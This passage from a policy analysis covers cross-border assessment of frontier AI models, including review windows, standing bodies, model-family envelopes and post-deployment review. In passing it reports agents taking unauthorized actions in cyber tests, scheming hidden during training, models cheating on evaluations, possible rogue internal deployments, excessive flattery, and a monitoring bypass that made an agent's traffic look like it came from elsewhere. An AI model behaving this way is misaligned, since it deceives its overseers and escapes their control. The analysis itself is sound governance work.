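Once access is settled, the main weakness is the time for testing. Twelve days is less than half of what METR had for GPT-5, and the three institutes have to test at the same time because testing one after another would take 36 days. The schedule also leaves no slack for accidents. In a recent series of cyber tests, AI agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, and AISI responded by stopping all related evaluations and disabling internal access to its most capable models. A one-week pause would leave only five days for testing.

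Four days is also very little time for governments to reply, because a ministry has to understand the joint report, consult its own security agencies and agree on a position. States without an institute would have seen no independent results until day 20, so they could mostly ask questions rather than form their own judgment.

The two days for checking fixes are the least realistic part of the schedule. If the institutes find a way around the safeguards, the developer might retrain the model on day 27. Retraining can change other behaviour too, so the institutes ought to repeat many of their tests, but they would have time only to confirm that the same workaround no longer works.

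A limited right to stop the clock would fix some of this. If the window could be extended by ten days when an accident interrupted testing or the developer changed the model, the longest wait would be 40 days, about a third of the lead that closed models have over open-weight ones. That short delay would be worth accepting to avoid deciding on a model that nobody has tested in its final form.

### Whether a short window is worth having

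The main argument for a short window is that governments and developers might use it. Resistance to the American draft with 90 days delayed the signing, while large developers accepted 30. A six-month procedure would protect nobody if no major state of origin joined it. Thirty days is also shorter than the usual gap between a developer's successive top models, so one assessment could end before the next began.

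However, officials may pass a model they have not been able to examine properly because the deadline has arrived. Customers may then read the approval as proof of safety. Smaller developers told Nolan that they fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models, even though the framework is voluntary and secret. The affected states might be worse off than with no procedure, because the state of origin could answer any later complaint by saying that it had consulted them.

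This objection applies strongly to a certificate but much less to the window itself. Tests that fit into a few weeks can catch gross hazards, and even an inconclusive result gives other governments reason to prepare. The danger comes from treating the end of the window as a verdict on safety. States could avoid much of it by requiring a published statement on day 30 that identifies the version tested, the access each institute had, and the hazards nobody examined. METR's report on GPT-5 listed its omissions in a single sentence, so this would add little work.

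## Standing assessment of developers and of models in training

In a standing assessment, a permanent body arranges confidentiality and access once and keeps that access across releases, so it doesn't spend the first days of each short assessment window on preparation. The body can follow each model from training onward, or it can review the developer as a whole every few months, covering whatever models exist at the time. Following each model gives more detail, but reviewing the developer takes less work and also covers matters that aren't specific to one model, such as the security of the company's computers.

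### What happens before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that safety review should not depend on public release. Before any customer has access, an outsider could steal a model's weights, an employee could misuse it, or an AI agent working inside the company could pursue goals nobody gave it. METR still considered tests before release necessary, mainly to prevent misuse by customers, but it wanted developers to check for dangerous abilities before staff used a model widely. The July 2026 escapes supported part of this argument.

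Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

Assessing a model during training can also reveal behaviour that tests of the finished model would miss. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes research on OpenAI's o3 in which the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent during reinforcement learning. The paper also cites evidence that signs of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal of its own, can grow during training and then disappear from view because the model learns to express them innocuously.

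### Permanent commissions on shared rivers

In the pulp mills case, Uruguay bypassed the commission that receives plans for the River Uruguay. The commission has equal numbers of members from Argentina and Uruguay. Its weakness is that each delegation has one vote, so either can block a decision. It became more useful after the 2010 judgment, when the two governments gave it a scientific committee, with experts from both countries, that could enter the working mill up to twelve times a year.

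The United States and Canada have a stronger body, the International Joint Commission, which has three members from each country. Under the Boundary Waters Treaty of 1909, anyone who wants to build a dam that would change water levels across the border generally needs the commission's approval. It decides by majority, attaches conditions and appoints boards to check compliance. The commission approved a hydroelectric project on the St. Lawrence River in 1952 and was still revising the rules for the river's flow in 2016. But a permanent body can also be slow. The study behind the 2016 revision began in 2000.

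A similar commission for AI would routinely receive training plans and test results, and affected states would have their own members on it. It would need a legal right to this information, because a commission that depends on governments or companies to volunteer it can be left with only a summary written for the public, as the River Uruguay commission was in 2003. The commission would not need the power to approve models, which goes further than consultation.

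### Rolling review of medicines

In a rolling review, a medicines regulator assesses data as they arrive instead of waiting for a complete application. The European Medicines Agency began reviewing laboratory data on the BioNTech–Pfizer Covid-19 vaccine on 6 October 2020, before the companies announced their first efficacy results on 9 November. The companies applied for authorization on 1 December, and the agency recommended it on 21 December. The agency assessed the formal application in only 20 days because it had started reviewing data 56 days earlier. Its standard timetable allows up to 210 days, not counting pauses while the company answers questions.

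A body that followed a model through training could save time in the same way, though probably less. The vaccine's composition stayed the same, so the October laboratory data still applied in December, but early tests of a model may not apply to the finished version. The body could settle some matters early, such as the data centre's security and the design of the tests, but it would have to repeat the tests of dangerous abilities near the end.

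### Notices and safety cases during training

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act already requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore arrive before training ends, and sometimes before it starts. When the model comes from the United States or China, the EU is in the position of an affected state, so this requirement is the closest thing in current law to cross-border notification of a frontier model.

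The notice is still limited. It comes from the company rather than its government, does not start a standstill period, and mainly has to show that the model meets the threshold. Developers submit the safety evidence later, in model reports under the EU's Code of Practice. Countries outside the EU receive neither the notice nor the reports.

A standing body could make early notices more useful by checking them against later events. Belfield points out that the planned computation, training time and data should roughly match the capability a company expects, and that a mismatch is a reason to ask questions. After training, the body could also check whether outside testers got as many weeks as the company had promised.

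Safety cases can keep the assessment up to date. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) adapts a method from self-driving cars that ties the argument's claims to measurable indicators. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack alone, and supports this with a low score on a set of hacking tasks. If a later version scores above an agreed limit, software flags the claim and every conclusion that depends on it. Reviewers then recheck that part of the argument instead of rereading the whole file.

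This approach is only as reliable as its indicators. METR's three incompatible estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how unreliable a score can be when the model cheats. More generally, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make standardized claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly verify, and that a good alignment score may show only that training taught the model to do well on the test. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators also ask technical staff whether today's alignment methods will still work in three, six and twelve months. The answers would be opinions, but they might give other governments earlier warning than any score would.

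### Reviewing the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should apply to large developers rather than to particular models. They criticize thresholds based on training computation, citing OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶-operation threshold in a 2024 California bill. Such models also improve when given more time to think, which does not add to their training computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers.

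Assessing developers is attractive for transboundary assessment because the list of developers changes slowly, so affected states could agree on access and secrecy with a handful of companies before any particular model existed. But a rule that selects developers by spending could miss a small company that post-trains someone else's open-weight model into a good hacking tool, so a standing body would still need a way to cover individual models.

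METR has already tried a review of this kind. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to recur periodically rather than with each release. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them very hard to shut down, a finding that an assessment of a single product for sale would not have produced.

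Developers also report on themselves. Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy commits it to publishing a risk report every three to six months. In its February report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found that the report did not adequately support it, so a periodic report is much more useful when an outsider checks it.

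American states have begun to require parts of this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, finds that California and New York leave outside review optional while Illinois makes it compulsory. From 2028, Illinois' SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, including the duty to publish a safety framework, so a developer could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. At the recent pace, a developer would release about six top models between audits.

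### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, for supervising AI to an agreed minimum standard. The proposal is modeled on civil aviation, where an international organization checks how well governments oversee their airlines. Certified countries could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling them specialized chips.

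National regulators would still deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would see fewer secrets. The organization could also monitor companies directly for governments that wanted help, which would suit countries with few experts. However, an affected state would learn from a certificate only that another country's supervision is generally adequate, and would learn nothing about the model due out next month. Certification also requires a country to have some supervision to certify. The American framework is voluntary and secret, so the organization would have to refuse the United States a certificate or set a standard so low that the certificate meant little.

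### A model released two months after a review

Suppose a standing body reviews a developer on 1 January and 1 July each year, and the developer plans to release a new model on 1 March. Other governments can still learn a good deal from the January review, but it leaves out most of what they would want to know about the new model.

| Subject | What the January review covers | What it misses about the March model |
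|---|---|---|
| Security of the weights | How well the developer protects its models | Any changes since January |
| Monitoring of internal agents | How much the system catches with existing models | Whether the new model can evade it |
| Release decisions | Who can delay a release, and on what evidence | Whether the company followed its rules this time |
| Dangerous abilities | Results for existing models and a forecast for the next | The actual results |
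| Safeguards | How well earlier ones worked | Whether users can get around the new ones |

A review of OpenAI in early July 2026, for example, would have come two months before GPT-6 Astra crossed the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Waiting for the July review would take longer than it seems, because reviewers also need time to write. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report assessed its models as of 15 July. METR published two reviews of it. The first, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 20 October. The second, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early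 warning threshold. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and Fable 5.2 followed four days later. Some of these may already have existed inside the company in July. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists METR's separate evaluation of Opus 5.5, dated 22 September.

With the same delay, findings on the March model would appear on 22 October, nearly eight months after its release. The developer might have removed it from its own apps by then.

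More frequent reviews have a limited effect because they don't shorten publication time. A model released at a random point in a six-month cycle waits an average of three months for the next review and about 3.7 more for publication, or about 6.7 months in all. Holding reviews every three months would reduce the total to about 5.2 months. Keeping the six-month cycle but publishing within one month would reduce it to 4 months.

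Even then, the model would be on sale before anyone outside had reviewed it. The developer therefore needs an interim duty to notify the body between reviews, at three points:

- when it plans a training run, with the expected computation and capability
- before staff use the model widely, with the first tests of dangerous abilities
- at least 14 days before any outside access, with results on the same tests as in January and a list of the January findings that no longer hold

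The body would pass a summary of each notice to the affected states, since otherwise only the state of origin would benefit. If the results stayed within limits set in January, the release could go ahead on 1 March. If they crossed a limit or nobody could interpret them, the body would open a targeted review, and the developer would have to wait up to 30 more days, until 31 March at the latest. Affected states should be able to request such a review too. OpenAI had enough early evidence of Astra's hacking ability to tighten its internal security, so a duty like this would probably have produced a warning well before the launch.

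The interim duty relies on the developer to report honestly and on time. A body that reviewed the company only twice a year might not realize that a notice was missing. This is a good reason to combine the periodic review with a few resident staff, who would probably hear about a new model soon after employees began using it.

### Keeping reviewers independent

People who work inside a company for years may come to share its views. METR has been unusually open about the pressure on it. In the February and March exercise, companies could withdraw without public notice until they approved the use of their private information. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, but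 another government would reasonably want a reviewer that did not depend on the company's goodwill.

The terms for outside evaluators are improving. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues but made no redactions. That month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments but does accept free use of the models. Anthropic has also hired Accenture, a consulting firm whose business includes helping customers adopt AI.

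To limit capture by industry, the United States makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the resident team's findings be checked periodically by colleagues from outside the company. According to a Lawfare article on a proposed self-regulatory body for AI, careful governance is the best protection against capture. For a standing body, the most important protection would be a legal right of access, because a company could not then end a review when it disliked the results.

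### Secrecy

Evaluators with more access may be able to publish less. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it described what was missing. A foreign government reading the report would have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

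Cotra would make the evidence public, because a young science needs many people to check it. Charnock and colleagues would let companies redact only sensitive information and have evaluators say whether each redaction affects the conclusions. Neither solution fully works across borders. Complete openness could give the methods to rivals and attackers, and a confidential version shared with twenty governments might leak. It seems more practical for affected states to appoint experts to the body. These experts would see everything on the premises and report their conclusions to their governments. Nuclear inspections work somewhat like this. International inspectors visit agreed points in a facility, the host state's representatives may accompany them, and a state can refuse an individual inspector.

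### Cost

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least a billion dollars over five years in evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which adds that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. A small team can still find a lot. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitored its own AI agents and found that changing one setting could make an agent's traffic appear to come from elsewhere, so the monitoring system ignored it.

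American nuclear plants have at least two resident inspectors each. If each of seven frontier developers had six, the body would need 42 people, twice as many as the 21 needed to review each flagship release separately. The extra staff would cover security, internal use and unreleased models, which reviews of individual releases mostly miss. The shortage of qualified people is a bigger obstacle than the cost, and it gets worse if every affected state tries to build its own team.

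### Whether other countries would trust the body

Most of the leading developers are American, so the resident staff would work mainly in the United States, under American law. Other governments have reason to worry about this, because the kind of licence rule that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 could also bar foreign inspectors from the building. A standing body would therefore need a permanent exemption from export controls. The United States would have worries too. Trager and colleagues warn that states might try to use a monitoring organization to obtain the developers' technology.

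An assessment body's location matters less if other countries choose some of its staff. The International Joint Commission has offices in both Canada and the United States and equal numbers of members from each. The European Medicines Agency is a better model for large groups of states, because it appoints two national experts to lead each assessment and lets the other members comment and vote. For the BioNTech–Pfizer vaccine, whose applicant was a German company, the two experts came from Sweden and France. An AI body could have an American team and a foreign team review each developer separately, and publish any disagreement.

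## One assessment for a family of models

Governments could also assess a family of models once and let developers release later members on short notice. A family here means a set of models similar enough in origin, capability and safeguards for one assessment to cover them all. This works fairly well for cheaper versions and small updates, but much less well for a developer's next flagship model, which is usually the one that worries other governments.

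### Why product names don't define a family

OpenAI has used the name Sol in GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2. Sol was the company's best model in GPT-5.6, but since GPT-6 it has been the cheaper model below Astra. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Sol at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol below its critical threshold for cybersecurity but rates GPT-6.2 Sol critical, so an assessment of "Sol" would still have applied after the hazard had increased.

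Version numbers are also a poor guide to which models can share an assessment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report, covers both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the card gives the two models the same ratings for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical capabilities, but only Astra reaches the "high" level for AI self-improvement. A government could therefore treat them as one family when assessing hacking risks, but not when assessing the risk of AI automating AI research.

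Models with different names can be closely related, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are, even though their safeguards differ. But a shared origin is not enough to place models in the same family, since post-training alone made GLM-5.3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2. A workable definition of a model family has to start from a particular hazard and then compare the models' measured capabilities and safeguards as well as their origin.

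### How an envelope would work

Pilots use the word "envelope" for the range of speeds and altitudes at which an aircraft can fly safely. An envelope for AI models would be a set of limits that the state of origin and the affected states agree on in advance.

| Part of the envelope | Example of a limit | A release that would leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can complete hacking tasks that take an expert up to 15 hours | A new model that can complete 20-hour tasks |
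| Safeguards | Refuses to write working attacks | A version with looser safeguards for approved security firms |
| Uses | Online access only | Publication of the weights |

The first model would go through a full transboundary assessment. The assessors would also have to ask whether its safeguards would be good enough for any model within the limits, including models not yet built. For each later release within the limits, the developer would send the affected states a list of changes and the results of a standard set of tests, perhaps a week before release. A state that thought the release fell outside the limits could object. A release outside the limits would need its own full assessment.

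Publishing a model's weights should always count as leaving the envelope, even if the model's capabilities fall within it, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the safeguards away.

### Assessing a plan before its projects

A government that wants twenty wind farms along its coast can assess the whole programme before it considers any single site. The Kyiv Protocol to the Espoo Convention, adopted in 2003 and in force since 2010, requires this kind of strategic assessment for plans and programmes that set the framework for later projects in fields such as energy, transport and mining. If a plan is likely to have significant effects abroad, the state of origin must notify the affected state as early as possible before adopting the plan.

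The later assessment of each wind farm can then focus on what nobody knew at the planning stage, such as the condition of the seabed at that site. Environmental lawyers call this tiering. It shortens project assessments but does not remove the need for them, because the Espoo Convention still applies to each listed project likely to do significant harm abroad.

The United States does something similar with "programmatic" reviews. Under amendments that Congress passed in 2023, an agency can rely on such a review for five years unless there are substantial new circumstances or information. After that, it must re-evaluate the analysis before relying on it again. A time limit is a good idea for AI too, but it would have to be far shorter, since ChatGPT did not exist five years before OpenAI launched GPT-6.2.

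Wind farms suit this method because the government can decide at the start how many turbines it will allow and roughly how large they will be. An AI developer can set a budget for computation, but it doesn't know what the resulting model will be able to do.

### When a change is major

Article 6 of the 2001 articles requires a new authorization for any "major change" in a hazardous activity, and for any change that would make a harmless activity hazardous. Neither the articles nor the Espoo Convention, which uses the same phrase, defines "major". Parties to the convention have therefore interpreted it differently, and one treated a 30 percent change as major. EU law requires an assessment if the extension of a large project would by itself exceed the size threshold for a new project of that kind. For other changes, national authorities consider the likely effects.

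A size rule gives companies a reason to expand in steps that each stay below the threshold. In 1999, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland for setting thresholds for projects such as peat extraction without taking account of their cumulative effect. It held that a country could not let developers avoid assessment by splitting up a project.

Size can also be the wrong measure. In 2014 the parties to the Espoo Convention endorsed a finding that Ukraine had breached it by extending the life of two old reactors at the Rivne nuclear plant without a transboundary assessment. The extension counted as a major change even without construction work. The AI equivalent would be giving an old model new tools or a new group of users without changing its weights.

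A 30 percent rule would be hard to apply to AI because it is unclear what the percentage should measure. On Epoch AI's index, even GPT-6 Astra scored only about 2.5 percent higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators issue a type certificate for an aircraft design, and each aircraft the manufacturer then builds only has to be checked against that design. If the manufacturer changes the design, it can usually apply for an amended certificate, and the regulator concentrates on the parts that changed. This method has a good record overall, but it failed badly with the 737 MAX.

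Boeing's original 737 received its certificate in 1967. In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to that certificate. The MAX had larger engines mounted further forward, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far as originally planned. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it on two flights that crashed, killing 346 people.

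In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from several countries' aviation authorities, found that the certification documents had not treated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. It recommended that regulators judge every change by its effect on the whole aircraft.

That advice is even more important for AI models. An engineer can usually say which parts of an aircraft a new engine affects, but post-training for one skill can change almost any part of a model's behaviour. A developer that has improved only a model's coding should therefore rerun all the safety tests, including those that seem unrelated to coding. Many of them are automated, so this need not take long.

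### Planned changes to medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get changes approved in advance, under a law passed in 2022. In its guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA asks for a "predetermined change control plan" with a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

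Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, and its manufacturer expects to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The plan would specify the test images and the lowest acceptable accuracy. If the retrained program fell short, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. Teaching the program to find tumours would be a new use and would need a new application.

This is stricter than an envelope, since the FDA approves particular changes rather than every product within certain limits. It works because the program performs one task and doctors can check the answers. A plan to make a frontier model "better at coding" would be far too broad, because the same training could make the model better at hacking. But a plan could reasonably cover narrow changes, such as shorter answers or additional safeguards, if the developer still reran the safety tests.

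### The EU's test for similar models

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the EU's voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, already has a rule for model families. In its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out when a company may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The company compares the models separately for each major risk, so a model can qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

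The reference model must normally have completed a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report. (Models that were on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 are exempt from this condition.) The company must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and must have no other reason to consider its risk unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

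- The company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible errors and minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- It has no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

A company whose model qualifies does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release two or three new best models in that time.

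*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, explains the rule with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. If Anthropic shows that Opus, the strongest, is safe and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, it can assess those two more lightly. Cheaper models like these made up about a third of the main OpenAI and Anthropic releases between August 2025 and November 2026. The rule would rarely help with a new best model, which normally scores higher than anything the company has already assessed.

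The code does not expressly prevent a company from using a model that qualified this way as the reference for the next. Each model could then be slightly more capable than the last, and the "minor increases" would accumulate.

The same chapter sets deadlines for model reports, in which companies explain to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable.

| Event | When the company must act |
|---|---|
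| Launch of a model | Report due by launch, or up to 15 business days later if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report |
| A deliberate change that materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk | New assessment and updated report complete before the change reaches the market |
| Another event with the same effect, such as a serious incident | Update within a reasonable time |
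| No such event | Update every six months for the company's most capable models |

The last duty does not apply if the model is unchanged, if a more capable one is due in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every risk. This duty will rarely matter much, because leading developers usually replace their best models well within six months. The rule on deliberate changes has more effect because it applies before the change goes on sale, but the company itself judges whether a change is material.

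Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations. A model that fell outside its family's assessment would therefore need about four weeks of testing, roughly the length of the American review window.

### What counts as a new model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model as starting with its large pretraining run and including everything the original developer does to it afterwards. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would count as one model under this definition. The developer must still assess the risks throughout the model's life. But because one model can span several releases, whether a release is a new model is the wrong test for deciding when to notify other governments.

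Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for the result only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk. The Commission's rough indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's training computation, and the original is in the AI Act's highest risk class, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that the one-third test never applies to the original developer.

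The Commission admits that few modifications may currently reach this level. The indicator is much too high for cross-border safety, because removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes only a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it.

California's SB 53 uses a vaguer test. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Mayer Brown (2025) adds that the report is due before or at release, so other governments may have no time to respond.

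The law does not define "substantially modified" but requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a model qualifies. This lets outsiders check whether a company follows its own criteria, but two companies could make the same change and only one would have to report it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts gave the state's Attorney General the power to make rules about the law's definitions. In the final version, a state department can only recommend that the legislature change the definitions. Affected states would need a common definition, preferably one based on test results.

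### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively, praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI explained in early May that it had combined several changes, among them a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, and the combined changes did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and went ahead with the release.

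This update would probably have stayed within an envelope that covered only capability, safeguards and uses. The model had the same name and origin, and nobody suggested that it had become better at anything dangerous. The envelope therefore also needs limits on behaviour, but these work only for behaviour that someone has thought to test. The experts' unease was the best warning OpenAI had, so a serious concern from an experienced tester should be enough to trigger a full assessment, even if all the scores are within the limits.

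Flattery is a mild problem by the standards of transboundary harm, but the same method could just as easily miss a change that made an AI agent more likely to ignore the limits of its task.

### Three models on one test network

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a much clearer case of a model that did not belong in its predecessor's family. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the network. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

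AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These are good reasons not to assume that the public version could break into a real company. They matter less for comparing the models if all three worked under the same conditions.

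Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a security company that tests AI models, also found large differences between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor.

| Success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy tasks | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium tasks | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard tasks | 17% | 39% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Astra scored four points higher than Sol on Epoch AI's index, so it would have counted as part of Sol's family under an envelope that allowed a five-point increase on that index, but not under one based on hacking tests.

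It is harder to say whether GPT-6.2 Astra belongs in the same family as GPT-6 Astra. Both succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, so their success rates there don't show which is more dangerous. Assessors would need to test them on a harder network or compare their time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, for example, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computation.

AISI published these results 89 days after GPT-6 Astra launched. OpenAI's critical rating had already shown that Astra required its own assessment. But a new test can also reveal a difference that earlier tests missed, and affected states should then be able to reopen the assessment of a model already in use. They would have practical reasons to do so. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in response to the result, the UK's National Cyber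 Security Centre said organizations must reassess their resilience now.

### Three releases and a faulty test

An envelope can also fail gradually. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, if a developer releases a new best model every 67 days, as OpenAI has on average, each can complete tasks about 38 percent longer than the last.

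Suppose governments fully assess model A, which can complete 10-hour tasks, and set a 15-hour limit for its family. The developer then releases models B, C and D, each able to complete tasks 40 percent longer than the model before it. The test measures A and B correctly but understates C and D by a quarter. This could happen if the test capped computation too low to measure the newer models' full capability. AISI has found that raising such caps changes the measured capability.

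| Model | True task length | Measured task length | Measured increase over the previous model | Within the 15-hour limit, as measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 hours | 10 hours | | Yes |
| B | 14 hours | 14 hours | 40% | Yes |
| C | 19.6 hours | 14.7 hours | 5% | Yes, wrongly |
| D | 27.4 hours | 20.6 hours | 40% | No |

If the rule compared each model with the previous one and allowed increases of up to 50 percent, all three would pass. Model D can complete tasks almost three times as long as model A can, but no government would have assessed it in full. A fixed limit of 15 hours stops model D but not model C, whose true ability is almost twice that of model A.

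Governments could add a safety margin. If they know that the test may understate ability by a quarter, they should accept only models that measure 11.25 hours or less, three quarters of the limit. This rule correctly sends model C to a full assessment. It also sends model B to one that it turns out not to need, which seems acceptable.

The margin allows an increase of only 12.5 percent over model A, much less than the usual increase from one top model to the next. Nearly every new top model would need a full assessment, and a shared assessment for the family would save time only on updates and cheaper versions.

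Governments could instead set the limit at 30 hours from the start. With the same margin, all three models would correctly pass. But when assessing model A, officials would have to judge whether its safeguards could contain a model three times as capable. They might be able to judge this for safeguards like restricting access to vetted organizations, which depend fairly little on the model's capability. Making the same judgment about monitoring software would be reckless, because a more capable model may learn to evade it.

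The EU code and SB 53 both let developers make the first judgment about whether a release fits the family's assessment, and developers have an interest in finding that it does. It would be safer for a standing body to run the standard tests. The body could probably do so within a week, and it could keep some tests secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

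## Review after deployment as a substitute

Under post-deployment review, governments monitor a model in use, collect incident reports and reassess the model, with the power to restrict or withdraw it. International law already requires something similar in addition to prior assessment. If post-deployment review replaced prior assessment, other governments would have no say until people were already using the model. This is reasonable for a model on the developer's own servers if any harm would show up soon, grow slowly and be repairable, but it is hard to defend for published weights or for harm on the scale of a pandemic.

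### Duties that continue after approval

In the pulp mills case, the International Court of Justice held that a state must both assess a project before carrying it out and monitor its effects continuously once it starts, where necessary throughout the project's life. The Court also held that Uruguay had to keep monitoring the Botnia mill.

Article 7 of the Espoo Convention provides for a "post-project analysis", which UNECE's brochure on the procedure lists as an optional last step. Any of the states concerned can request one, and they then decide whether to do it and how thorough to make it. If either state then finds significant harm across the border, or something that may cause it, that state must inform the other immediately. The two then consult on how to reduce the harm.

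Article 12 of the 2001 articles requires the states to keep exchanging information for as long as the activity lasts. The International Law Commission expects the affected state to share what it knows too. This would be useful for AI, because the victims of a cyberattack may notice a problem before the developer does. The exchange can continue after the activity ends, and the Commission's example is nuclear power, which leaves waste behind. Downloaded model weights are similar, because people can keep using them after the developer retires the model.

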